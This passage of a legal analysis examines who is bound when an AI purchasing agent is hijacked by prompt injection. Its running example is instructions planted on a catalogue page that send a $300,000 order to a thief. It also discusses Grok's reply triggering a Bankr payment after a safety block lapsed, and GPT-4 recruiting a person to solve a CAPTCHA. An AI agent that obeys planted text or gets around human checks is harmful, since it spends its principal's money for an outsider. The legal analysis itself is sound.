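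The protection for individuals doesn't extend to a company whose software went wrong. Northfield could use the first rule only if it had agreed on a procedure with Harbor, for example that both companies would confirm any order above $50,000 by telephone. Even then Harbor could object that nothing went wrong in transmission, since the order arrived exactly as Northfield's agent had sent it.

Northfield's remaining argument is mistake. According to the drafters' summary, a party can avoid a contract if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other party had reason to know of the mistake. Northfield would argue that the size of the order and the unfamiliar address gave Harbor reason to know. Harbor would reply that Northfield accepted the risk by giving an agent access to its ordering system without a hard limit. A court would also have to decide whether a company has made a mistake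 when its software is deceived.

### The two UNCITRAL model laws

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can enact with or without changes. Two of them deal with attribution but use the word in different senses, as UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its official guide to the newer law.

#### Article 13 of the 1996 law

Under article 13 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which more than 90 countries had enacted by 2024, a message counts as the named sender's if it came from someone with authority to act for that sender, or from a system the sender had programmed to operate automatically. The recipient can sometimes rely on a message even after the named sender has proved that an unauthorized person sent it, mainly when the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the named sender had agreed to beforehand.

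Northfield's own automated system sent the order, so article 13 probably attributes it to Northfield even without that last rule. The article's provision on errors would do little to help Northfield. It prevents a recipient from relying on a message if the recipient knew or should have known that transmission had introduced an error, and this order reached Harbor intact.

#### Articles 5 and 7 of the 2024 law

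UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, partly with AI systems in mind. It covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different results from the same input. Article 5 is similar to section 14 of the US act in that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

Article 7 begins with the parties' own agreement. If they have agreed on a procedure for attribution, in a master contract or in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. If they haven't, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". UNCITRAL wants this to be the person with the strongest objective link to the action and lists factors that may help to identify them. Most of these point to Northfield:

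| Factor | Northfield order |
|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | Northfield |
| Who controlled the system's settings and the action | Northfield controlled the settings, while the outsider prompted this particular order |
| Who benefited from the action | Mainly the outsider, who took the goods |
| The nature and purpose of the contract | A purchase of parts, which is what Northfield uses the agent for |
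| Trade usage and the parties' earlier practice | Earlier orders from the same agent were Northfield's, though smaller and for other addresses |

A company can be the user of software that another company runs. If Northfield rented its purchasing agent from a software provider whose computers do all the work, Northfield would still normally be the user. The model law does not affect any claim Northfield has against the provider. A purchasing firm might instead use a software agent on Northfield's behalf. Article 7 could then attribute the order to the purchasing firm, and agency law would determine whether the order binds Northfield, since UNCITRAL did not intend the article to displace agency law.

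Under article 7, nobody can defeat attribution solely by showing that the result was unexpected. The article identifies the person behind the system's output, regardless of that person's state of mind or whether they knew about the individual steps the system took. If state of mind mattered, a company could disown any result it disliked, leaving only the system, which has no legal personality, to blame. UNCITRAL leaves complaints about unexpected results to other rules, such as the law of mistake and, where a country has enacted it, article 8.

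#### Optional article 8 and interference by outsiders

Article 8 lets a company escape the consequences of an action that is attributable to it. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions are both met:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

UNCITRAL's guide applies article 8 to programming errors, transmission errors and "third-party interference". The guide doesn't discuss prompt injection, but an outsider who plants instructions for an agent is interfering in an ordinary sense of the word. Article 8 covers only actions already attributed to a party, so applying it to interference implies that interference alone doesn't stop an action from being attributed to the user under article 7.

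Northfield would have some difficulty with the first condition. The test is what a company in its position could reasonably have expected, not what it actually expected. Harbor could cite the warning by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that companies should assume some prompt injections will succeed. Northfield would answer that the article refers to "the action", and that knowing attacks are possible is different from expecting a $300,000 order for delivery to a stranger. Northfield's reading fits the words better, but a court might be unsympathetic to a company that had left its only spending limit where injected text could override it.

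The second condition depends on what Harbor knew or should have known. No employee knew about the order when Harbor's agent accepted it within seconds, so actual knowledge is probably impossible to prove. The alternative test avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable person in Harbor's situation would have known. The order's size and the new address suggest that something was wrong. Harbor could respond that growing manufacturers place bigger orders and open new sites. The most important evidence would probably be how suppliers usually treat a first large order to a new address.

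If Northfield proves both conditions, Harbor can't enforce the order and loses $168,000. If Northfield doesn't prove both and has no other defense, it pays for the order and loses $240,000. The article doesn't divide the loss between them, even if both were careless.

#### Whether the 2024 law applies

The United Nations General Assembly recommended the 2024 model law to governments that December, but the recommendation has no legal force in a dispute. Before relying on the model law, a lawyer has to check which country's law governs the contract, whether that country has enacted it, and whether the enactment includes article 8, which is optional. UNCITRAL publishes a table of enactments. Where these rules don't apply, companies can adopt similar ones by contract.

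### Where the rules diverge

Applied to the Northfield order, the approaches differ less on whose message it was than on what Northfield can argue afterwards.

| Approach | Is the order Northfield's? | Northfield's main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law by analogy | Only if the agent had actual or apparent authority | The agent exceeded its limit, and Harbor had reason to doubt its authority |
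| US act, sections 9, 10 and 14 | Probably, since its own tool sent it | Mistake |
| 1996 model law, article 13 | Probably, since its own system sent it | Rules outside the article, such as mistake |
| 2024 model law without article 8 | Probably, since Northfield is the user | Rules outside the model law, such as mistake |
| 2024 model law with article 8 | Probably, since Northfield is the user | Harbor should have known that Northfield did not expect the order |

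Under apparent authority, mistake or article 8, a court will ask what Harbor should have concluded from an unusually large order to an unfamiliar address. The choice of approach may still decide who bears the burden of proof. A supplier that relies on apparent authority normally has to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, whereas a buyer that pleads mistake normally has to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake. Article 8 leaves the burden of proof to other law.

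The rules diverge more if a thief steals the agent's credentials and writes the order himself. Under section 9 of the US act, proof of the theft should prevent the order from being attributed to Northfield, because neither Northfield nor its software did anything. Under article 13 of the 1996 law, Harbor might still be able to hold Northfield to the order if Harbor had properly carried out an agreed check. Article 7 of the 2024 law doesn't settle this because it doesn't cover authentication, meaning whether a message really came from the party it names.

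### Attribution does not settle liability

The company behind the message does not necessarily have to pay. Under section 9 of the US act, the effect of a message attributed to a company depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. Assuming that attribution settles who pays is a common mistake at this stage, and parts of the legal texts encourage it. According to the drafters' introduction to the same act, for example, the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine".

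UNCITRAL adds to the confusion by using "attribution" in two senses. Article 13 of the 1996 law can hold a company responsible for an impostor's message, so in practice it allocates some of the risk of fraud. Article 7 of the 2024 law only connects a system's output to a person and expressly leaves the legal consequences to other rules. A lawyer who cites a decision on Article 13 as authority on Article 7 would therefore overstate what the decision supports.

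If Harbor proves that the order was Northfield's, it has shown only that Northfield made it an offer. Harbor still needs a contract that Northfield can't avoid, and on the agency approach it must also prove authority. Even if attribution fails, Harbor could still sue Northfield for negligence.

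## Test whether the other side could rely on apparent authority

Because the order exceeded the agent's internal limit, Harbor's claim for the price depends on apparent authority if the court applies agency law. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, Harbor must show:

1. a manifestation, meaning words or conduct by which Northfield conveyed that the agent had authority;
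2. a belief on Harbor's part, traceable to that manifestation, that the agent had authority;
3. good reason for the belief.

English lawyers call the doctrine ostensible authority and treat it as a kind of estoppel, which holds someone to an impression they created once another person has acted on it. In *Freeman & Lockyer v. Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), the English Court of Appeal required that the representation come from someone with actual authority to manage the company's business, and that the third party enter the contract because of it. Section 2.03 does not separately require the third party to have acted on its belief, but a supplier that has already shipped the goods can usually satisfy either version. According to the law firm Thomsons, Australian law, like US law, disregards a company's internal limits on an agent's authority unless someone communicated them to the third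 party.

*Agency Law in Cyberspace* (DeMott, c. 2006) identifies two recurring kinds of dispute. One involves "a careless principal and a credulous third party, linked by a devious agent." In the other, the agent had authority, but the principal denies it after the deal goes badly. Apparent authority protects a third party who can't prove what the principal privately told the agent. The second kind of dispute could arise with AI agents. A company that regrets a purchase could claim that an outsider had hijacked its agent, and the supplier would need the company's logs to disprove it.

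### What a deployer can convey, and how much

A deployer rarely makes a formal statement about what its agent may do. Suppliers usually have to draw inferences from several weaker signs.

| What the deployer did | What a supplier can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote to suppliers that the agent may order | The agent may place ordinary orders on the account | Unusual sizes, goods or destinations |
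| Published an agent card at its own web address | The agent belongs to the company and does the listed tasks | Whether it may commit the company to pay |
| Gave the agent an account or login | The agent may use the supplier's system | Whether the company wanted this order |
| Paid for the agent's earlier orders | The agent may place similar orders | Orders far outside the pattern |

FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, similarly argues that a valid session, token or payment credential does not necessarily prove to an online merchant that the customer authorized this product from this seller at this time. The merchant may also receive this evidence from a platform rather than directly from the customer, which makes it harder to trace its belief in the agent's authority to anything the customer did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion about agent protocols,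 which can show that a system permitted an agent to act but not what legal authority the agent had.

Two cases that DeMott discusses show how much a court may infer from such signs. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), the railroad CSX sold old railcars to Albert Arillotta. He held no position at Recovery Express, but the company let him use its offices and gave him an email address at its domain. He dismantled the cars and took them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX then sued Recovery Express. The court accepted that the email address suggested some association between Arillotta and the company, but not that he could buy railcars on its behalf. Otherwise, it reasoned, even a night watchman with a company email address could make the same contracts as the president.

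The other case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), went against the company. Edison's company hired singers to perform beside its recordings so that audiences could compare the two. It had told its hiring agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised the singers unconditional fees. The court held the company to those promises because unconditional fees were standard in the music business, and the singers had no reason to suspect different terms just because the recitals were new.

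An account or login, like Arillotta's email address, does not establish apparent authority on its own. If a company openly puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing, suppliers can assume the agent has the powers that buyers in that trade usually have, much as with Edison's hiring agent in *Kidd*. But a supplier can rely on *Kidd* only if the disputed order is one that such buyers usually place.

### Why the agent's own assurances do not suffice

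Suppose Northfield's agent had said in its order that it was authorized to spend up to $500,000. Under agency law, that statement would not help Harbor. If agents could acquire authority by claiming it, anyone could spend a stranger's money by claiming to be the stranger's agent. In *CSX*, several of Arillotta's links to Recovery Express, including a shared phone number and mailing address, were known only from his own statements, so they could not support the claim of apparent authority.

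This rule is harder to apply to software because the deployer's computers send both the deployer's statements and the agent's. An agent card that Northfield's staff wrote and published is Northfield's statement, even though a machine delivers it. A sentence that the language model composes during a negotiation is the agent's. A court that regards the AI agent as a mere tool might not accept this distinction and might attribute everything the tool sends to Northfield. But Harbor should not be able to treat the software as an agent that needs authority and then use the software's own claim as proof that Northfield granted that authority.

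Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a company makes a manifestation just by deploying a branded customer-service chatbot, because customers can't tell which of its promises the company has approved. Her main example is a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The business refunded the deposit and canceled the order. Her argument is convincing for routine answers about refunds or delivery. It is weaker for the 80% discount, because putting a chatbot on a website hardly suggests that customers can talk it into giving goods away, and this customer had reason to know he had done that.

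A scholar named Oliver proposes treating a deployed AI agent as an open offer by its deployer to contract on whatever terms the agent proposes, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This would avoid the authority question entirely and spare courts from asking what software believed or intended. But it would also seem to bind the car dealer in another of the firm's examples, whose chatbot accepted $1 for a new car. Under apparent authority, the dealer wins easily because nobody could reasonably believe that it had authorized the sale.

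### Deceived employee or forger

An employee who falls for a trick can still bind the employer. If a fraudster phones Northfield's human buyer, pretends to be the head of production and asks for parts, the order binds Northfield as long as the buyer had actual or apparent authority and the supplier didn't know about the trick. But a forger who signs Northfield's name usually doesn't bind Northfield, because no one Northfield had put in charge of anything was involved.

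#### An agent deceived by what it read

The case for treating a hijacked agent like a forger's instrument is that the outsider may have dictated the whole order. A deceived human buyer still thinks about the purchase and believes it serves the employer. An agent that obeys planted text may exercise no judgment, so the outsider is using it much as a thief would use a stolen signature stamp. A language model receives facts and commands in the same stream of text, and many attacks mix them, so it would be hard to limit this argument to planted commands and treat planted falsehoods, such as a fake notice that the warehouse has moved, as ordinary deception.

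An agent that obeys an outsider is more like a corrupt employee than a forger. A purchasing clerk who takes bribes and orders whatever the briber wants can still bind the employer through apparent authority if the supplier is innocent. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), the House of Lords held a law firm liable to a client after its managing clerk tricked her into signing her property over to him, even though the firm gained nothing. The firm had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients, and the client had no way to see his motives. Harbor can make much the same argument about Northfield's agent, whatever the planted text contained.

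If the outsider had instead broken into Northfield's servers and replaced the agent's program with his own, the order would have come from software Northfield never chose, and the comparison with a forger would again fit better. Here, the catalogue page only supplied input to the program Northfield had chosen. Gervais and Nay, who would attribute AI systems' conduct to companies through agency law, would presumably also treat the hijacked agent like a deceived employee. DeMott reaches the same result by treating the program as a tool. She sees a program that malfunctions, even in ways its user didn't anticipate, as no different from a faulty fax machine, and she rejects the comparison with an employee on a "frolic" of his own.

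#### Stolen credentials

A thief who logs in with the agent's password and writes the order himself is close to a forger. Northfield told suppliers in its letter that its agent could place orders, but the thief is not its agent. Harbor's mistake was about who sent the order.

Harbor may have a claim in estoppel instead. Section 2.05 of the *Restatement* covers someone who made no manifestation of authority but either carelessly caused a belief that a deal was on their account, or knew of such a belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must have had good reason to act on the belief and changed its position for the worse. If Northfield had left the password in a public file, or had discovered the theft on Monday and warned nobody until Friday, Harbor could rely on this section for goods it shipped as a result. Because the section requires a harmful change of position,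 Northfield would argue that it owes only Harbor's $168,000 loss and not the $300,000 price.

A company that withdraws its agent's authority should also warn its suppliers. Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. A retired purchasing agent whose login still works could keep binding the company.

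#### An impostor with a convincing name

The case for apparent authority is even weaker for an outsider who registers an agent under an official-sounding name than for Arillotta, who had a real company email address. The company conveyed nothing about the outsider, so apparent authority fails. The answer could change if the company runs the platform and lists the impostor in its directory of approved agents, because the listing would be a manifestation by the company.

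#### An error without an attacker

When no outsider interfered, the deployer can't blame a thief or a forger, and the agent's mistake is like that of a clerk who misread the stock report. The supplier's case is strongest here, as long as the order looked normal.

A supplier can't believe that an agent has authority from a principal it doesn't know exists, so section 2.06 has a separate rule for undisclosed principals. A company that buys through an agent without revealing that the agent is buying for someone else can't later rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have assumed.

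### Whose belief counts when the supplier is software

Section 2.03 requires the third party to believe that the agent has authority, but nobody at Harbor saw the order before Harbor's own agent accepted it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on state of mind in deals between programs. The dispute was about mistake rather than authority, but the judges had the same difficulty finding a human state of mind behind a deal that no human made.

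Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, and orders on its exchange thinned out. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to calculate one. Quoine's system calculated that two customers might be unable to repay borrowed funds, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. On April 19, the programs made 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

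Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it or should have known. Four of the five judges disagreed and found Quoine in breach of contract. They thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

The majority also rejected the argument about B2C2's knowledge. Both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the majority looked to the knowledge of the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. It asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the preset price, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. The evidence suggested he had no such knowledge or purpose. He had chosen the price to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions,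 and he thought trades at that price unlikely. The majority refused to ask what the parties would have thought if they had met on a trading floor, because the parties had chosen to trade without any human review.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought this approach left out the most important evidence, which was what was happening in the market when the programs traded. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a fundamental error. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown." Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that trading by computer doesn't mean accepting every result of an obvious malfunction. He added that the law should be able to deal in the same way with a hacker who had cut the exchange off from its price data.

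Quoine's system had sold bitcoin that one customer mostly didn't have. Mance also doubted that Quoine could have had even ostensible authority to do this on the customer's behalf, though nobody had argued the point.

#### Applying the two views to AI agents

The majority's approach doesn't fit AI agents well. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes a deterministic program as one that applies preset rules to reach preset conclusions, and a language model doesn't work this way. Whoever set up Harbor's agent chose its instructions and tools, but didn't decide how it would respond to each order. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

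For apparent authority, it makes sense to assess belief and reasonableness separately. Harbor's belief can come from its staff, who received Northfield's letter and relied on it when they let their sales agent accept orders. The reasonableness of acting on that belief for this order should depend on what a sensible supplier would have concluded from the order and Harbor's records. Otherwise Harbor would gain a legal advantage by automating. A human sales clerk who noticed an unfamiliar address might have had to ask about it, and Harbor shouldn't escape that duty by replacing the clerk with software.

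The majority's best reply is that Northfield also chose to automate and could have insisted on human review of large orders. That is a good reason to hold Northfield to an order that looked normal. It is a weaker reason when any clerk would have queried the order, because both companies gave up human review and only Harbor could compare the new delivery address with the earlier ones.

One example in the majority judgment favors Harbor. If B tells A a falsehood that leads A to accept C's offer, and C neither knew of the falsehood nor took part in it, the majority could not see how the falsehood would undo the contract between A and C. This closely resembles a hijacking, with Northfield as A, the outsider as B and Harbor as C. But the example assumes that A itself agreed, so Harbor still has to show that the agent could agree on Northfield's behalf.

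### Imputed knowledge

Agency law attributes knowledge to a company through a rule called imputation. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement*, a principal generally counts as knowing the facts that its agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that imputation matters whenever the rights between a principal and a third party depend on whether the principal knew something.

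DeMott's later warning about borrowing agency rules piecemeal applies to both companies here. If Harbor treats Northfield's software as an agent to argue apparent authority, Northfield can treat Harbor's software the same way. Harbor would then count as knowing what its sales agent had processed, including the new address and the size of every earlier order. Harbor needs to prove it believed Northfield's software had authority, and that belief would look much less reasonable given what Harbor counted as knowing.

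Northfield's agent read the planted instructions. If their content counts as Northfield's knowledge, Harbor can argue that Northfield knew of the fraud before the order went out and did nothing. The *Restatement* makes an exception to imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal when the agent acts against the principal, intending to serve only itself or someone else. But software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and the exception does not apply when a third party dealt with the principal in good faith.

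Imputation also means the law treats a company as knowing what its agent reads, even if that is thousands of pages a day. A human buyer would probably notice a page with orders to ship parts to a stranger. An AI agent can process the same page without recognizing it as suspicious, and nobody at the company learns about it. A court could reduce the problem by imputing only facts that bear on the agent's task and that a competent person doing that task would have noticed. In Harbor's case, this rule would still cover the address.

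### Grok and Bankr

Bankr can't easily show that xAI authorized Grok to make payments. The press reports don't mention anyone at xAI saying so. Bankr itself made the rule that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and a third party can't create apparent authority by announcing how it will interpret someone else's posts. If the attacker supplied the membership NFT, that didn't come from xAI either. Grok's reply with the payment instruction was the agent's own statement, not xAI's.

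Bankr's best argument is that xAI let Grok post freely while its wallet publicly collected fees for more than a year. A company that knowingly lets someone keep acting for it can create apparent authority by staying silent. But Bankr's founder has said that no one at xAI administered the wallet, so it is hard to argue that xAI knew about the payments and accepted them. Estoppel based on carelessness doesn't require that knowledge, but Bankr would still have to show that it was justified in relying on a post by Grok as a genuine payment order.

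Bankr would struggle to show this, so apparent authority fails on the public evidence. By its founder's account, Bankr had once blocked Grok's replies as unsafe and lost the block in a rewrite, so nobody at Bankr seems to have decided that Grok had become trustworthy. Both views in *Quoine* lead to the same result, because the programmers knew about the danger and a reasonable operator with their experience would not have paid out on a reply from Grok without a further check.

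### The Northfield order

Harbor has much better evidence than CSX or Bankr had. Northfield's letter named the agent, the activity and the account, and mentioned no limit. Northfield had also honored earlier orders from the same agent. The first element is therefore fairly secure for an ordinary order of parts, and so is the second if the court accepts the belief of the staff who acted on the letter.

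The case depends on whether Harbor could reasonably extend that belief to this order. The order's size alone probably wouldn't defeat Harbor's claim. Customers sometimes place an order six times larger than any before, and a supplier who received a letter that stated no limit could fairly say Northfield should have mentioned one. The size of this order is a much weaker warning than a price 250 times the market rate.

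The delivery address is worse for Harbor. Northfield's letter covered orders on its account but did not mention shipping to addresses it had never used. Harbor was also shipping on credit, so it would have received no payment if the order proved false. The order's size and address together gave Harbor a reason to call Northfield before shipping, and a call would have cost almost nothing compared with $210,000 of parts. If Harbor's agent accepted the order within seconds but the parts left the warehouse days later, Harbor also had time to call. Strictly, apparent authority depends on what was reasonable when the agent accepted, but a court is likely to notice the missed opportunity.

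Small changes to the facts would make the answer clearer:

- An order for $60,000 to Northfield's usual address would almost certainly bind Northfield, even though it exceeds the secret limit.
- An order for $300,000 to the usual address would probably bind it, unless suppliers in the trade normally confirm orders of that size.
- An order for $300,000 to the new address, if the letter had mentioned the $50,000 limit, would not bind it.

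On the actual facts, Northfield has a slightly better case, because Harbor has to prove that its belief was reasonable and made no inquiry.

Mance's dissent would help Northfield less with a separate defense of mistake. He would have undone the *Quoine* trades partly because nobody suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Harbor, however, has already shipped the parts and can't get most of them back.

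### No agent to sue

When a human agent lacks authority, the third party can usually sue the agent. Under section 6.10 of the *Restatement*, someone who makes a contract for another without power to bind them gives an implied warranty of authority, in effect a promise that they have that power. The agent then owes damages, including the benefit the third party expected from the deal. The claim fails if the third party knew the agent lacked authority or if the principal ratifies the contract.

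If a human buyer had placed Northfield's order, Harbor could have claimed $258,000 from that person, covering its $168,000 loss and the $90,000 profit it expected. Few employees could pay that much, but an independent purchasing firm or its insurer might. Northfield's AI agent cannot give a warranty of authority because it is not a legal person. The developer didn't give such a warranty merely by supplying the software, because it didn't claim to be contracting for Northfield.

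The outsider is liable for fraud, but Harbor can sue him only if he is found. If Harbor's claim of apparent authority fails, agency law would normally let it sue whoever contracted as Northfield's agent without authority. Here the agent is software, which can't be sued, so Harbor has no such defendant unless another company was operating the agent for Northfield and made the contract in Northfield's name.

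## Follow the authority through sub-agents of other companies

Suppose Northfield's purchasing agent asks the sourcing agent of a third company, Quill, to buy $40,000 of parts for delivery to Northfield's plant. This time Quill's agent reads the poisoned catalogue page and orders $300,000 of parts from Harbor for delivery to the thief. The rest happens as before. Unlike an AI agent, Quill is a company that Harbor can sue. Whether Harbor should sue Quill or Northfield depends on Quill's legal role when its agent placed the order.

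### When an agent may appoint a subagent

An agent generally may not pass its authority to someone else without the principal's express or implied consent. Blycha and colleagues explain that this rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. The rule doesn't cover purely ministerial acts, such as delivering a signed order, because they involve no judgment.

Kolt draws on the *Restatement*'s commentary for two situations in which an agent can appoint a subagent. In one, the principal has said or done something that leads the agent to reasonably believe the principal consents. In the other, the agent can't reach the principal in an emergency and has to act to protect the principal's interests. Running short of parts on an ordinary working day is not an emergency, so Northfield's agent would need consent.

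That consent can be implied. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transportation. Permission to do a job covers whatever is proper, usual and necessary to do it. If buyers in Northfield's trade routinely use sourcing firms, permission to buy parts may include permission to hire one.

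Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a subagent is an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal. It can bind a principal that has never heard of it, and it owes that principal an agent's duties directly. If Northfield had outsourced its purchasing to an ordinary firm, and that firm had hired Quill, the firm would be liable to Northfield for losses Quill caused, even if it had chosen Quill carefully. The firm could then try to recover the money from Quill.

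### Subagent, co-agent, service provider or counterparty

Quill could have any of four roles:

- As a subagent, Quill acts for Northfield because one of Northfield's agents appointed it.
- As a co-agent, Quill acts for Northfield alongside its other agents and answers to Northfield alone. This would fit if Northfield's managers had signed up with Quill last year and the purchasing agent only sent requests under that contract.
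- As an independent service provider, Quill does work for Northfield, such as comparing prices, but has no power to commit Northfield to a purchase.
- As a counterparty, Quill buys parts from Harbor for itself and resells them to Northfield.

The *Restatement*'s commentary, which Kolt quotes, says that these roles are often unclear and that one actor "may occupy different roles at successive points" in the same dealings. A sourcing agent could compare prices as a service and then, within a minute, place the order as the customer's agent. The word "agent" in the message logs does not show that a participant was a legal agent, because A2A uses the word for every participant. The companies' dealings with each other are better evidence.

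| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Quill returned a list of offers and left the purchase to Northfield | Service provider |
| Quill ordered in Northfield's name, for a fee, and had to follow Northfield's instructions | Subagent or co-agent |
| Northfield's managers chose Quill themselves | Co-agent, if Quill had power to buy for Northfield |
| Quill ordered in its own name, owned the parts until resale and set its own price | Counterparty |
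| Quill ordered in its own name but passed on the exact cost and charged a commission | Agent that did not disclose its principal |

Commissions from suppliers can create a conflict of interest. Under sections 8.03 and 8.06 of the *Restatement*, an agent may not act for the other side of a deal unless its principal consents after learning the material facts. If Harbor was paying Quill to bring it customers, Northfield could question whose agent Quill was. Quill might reply that its terms disclosed the commission, but only Northfield's software had processed those terms.

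### Kolt's questions about agents that appoint agents

AI agents can already create other agents. Kolt gives the example of AutoGPT, an early system that starts additional agents to help with parts of a task. The question of subagency hardly matters while all the agents belong to Northfield, but it becomes important when one of them belongs to another company.

Kolt asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent. Agency law recognizes that authority in the two situations described above, but the ordinary situation depends on what the agent "reasonably believes". Kolt notes that saying what an AI agent believes is difficult and controversial.

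He also asks whether AI agents should be able to appoint people. In testing, researchers have already used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Under the *Restatement*, a human can be a subagent, but the agent who appoints them must also be a legal person, which an AI agent is not.

Should a subagent report only to the AI agent that appointed it, or also to the human principal, and whose interests should come first if they conflict? Section 3.15 gives a fairly clear answer for companies and people. A subagent is also the principal's agent, so it must be loyal to the principal and obey its lawful instructions. But Northfield can't instruct a subagent it doesn't know about, and Kolt points out that the human principal may know much less about the subagent than the appointing AI agent does. He doubts that agency law can fully resolve these problems.

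### Where the doctrine strains

Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a "person" whom an agent appoints. Quill counts as a person because it is an organization, but Northfield's software does not. Read literally, the section doesn't apply, because no legal agent appointed Quill.

Treating the software as an agent despite that difficulty creates another problem. The appointing agent's responsibility is valuable to a principal because it gives the principal someone to claim from, but Northfield's software has no money to pay a claim. Also, no one at Northfield chose Quill. Blycha and colleagues accept that the rule against delegation doesn't govern software, but they think its rationale may apply more strongly there, because an AI agent can create more sub-agents than any principal could review.

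#### The deployer as the appointing party

One reply is to treat Northfield as having hired Quill directly, using its own software as a tool. Quill would then be Northfield's agent and owe its duties to Northfield, so nobody would have to recover money from the software, which has no assets. This is the better reading when only two companies are involved. It also prevents Northfield from avoiding responsibility by saying that a machine chose Quill.

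Gabison and Xian (2025) write in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a company that carelessly chooses its own AI agent may be liable in tort for negligent selection. When that agent chooses other agents, Gabison and Xian expect courts to ask instead whether the company supervised it properly. Asking about supervision makes sense for Northfield, whose managers never considered Quill but did decide whether their software could hire outside help, and from whom.

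Gabison and Xian also warn that subagents are harder to control because they are further from the principal. They argue that holding only the coordinating agent liable gives no incentive to improve the agents below it. Making Northfield pay for everything would therefore leave Quill little reason to improve its defenses.

#### Consent in platform terms

Another reply is that the companies may have consented by contract. Desai and Riedl point out that a provider's terms of service will often govern the use of its AI agents. If Northfield and Quill joined a platform whose terms let members' agents hire one another, joining could count as the consent that agency law requires from both.

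A general clause like this has limited effect. Permission to hire a sourcing service doesn't imply permission for that service to spend $300,000. Harbor also can't base a claim of apparent authority on terms it never saw.

#### Appointments that last seconds

A person can be an agent for a single purchase, so even a very short appointment can be valid. Canceling it in time is harder, because under section 3.10 a principal's revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If Quill's agent orders four seconds after receiving the request, no manager at Northfield could realistically intervene, so Northfield has to restrict Quill's powers before the appointment begins.

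### Northfield, Quill and Harbor under each role

The table shows who bears the loss if Harbor's claim succeeds and the company it sues can pay.

| How Quill acted | Harbor's main claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Northfield's name, with apparent authority | $300,000 price from Northfield | Northfield loses $240,000 and can claim against Quill |
| In Northfield's name, without authority | $258,000 in damages from Quill | Quill loses $258,000 |
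| In its own name, as Northfield's undisclosed agent | $300,000 price from Quill, possibly also from Northfield | Quill loses $240,000 if it pays and keeps the recovered parts |
| In its own name, as a counterparty | $300,000 price from Quill | Quill loses $240,000 |

#### An order in Northfield's name

Harbor's case against Northfield is weaker here than in the original dispute. Northfield's letter didn't mention Quill or say that Northfield's agent could bring in other companies, and Quill's own claim to represent Northfield isn't evidence of authority. The answer might change if Northfield's agent had given Quill its login to Harbor's ordering system. The order would then have looked like all the earlier ones, and Harbor could also argue that Northfield had carelessly caused the confusion.

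Whether Quill was a subagent or a co-agent makes little difference to Harbor. If Quill was a co-agent, Harbor doesn't have to show that Northfield's software could appoint Quill, but Harbor still has to prove authority for this order. If Quill was only a service provider, it had no actual authority to buy anything.

If Harbor can't prove authority, it can sue Quill for breach of the implied warranty of authority that Quill gave by contracting in Northfield's name. Harbor can bring this $258,000 claim because Quill is a company. It could have brought the same claim against a human buyer, but not against Northfield's software.

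If Harbor proves apparent authority, Northfield must pay for the parts and can then try to recover the money from Quill. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority, and an order for $300,000 of parts exceeds a request for $40,000. But Quill's terms of service may limit this claim. Desai and Riedl expect providers of AI agents to disclaim any promise that the agents will work perfectly, as software companies already do. Such a disclaimer doesn't affect Harbor's claim against Quill unless Harbor agreed to it.

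#### An order in Quill's name

If Quill was secretly buying for Northfield, Quill is a party to the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that a supplier who doesn't know about the principal can only assess the agent's ability to pay, so the law lets the supplier enforce the contract against the agent. The same applies if Quill said it had a customer but didn't name Northfield.

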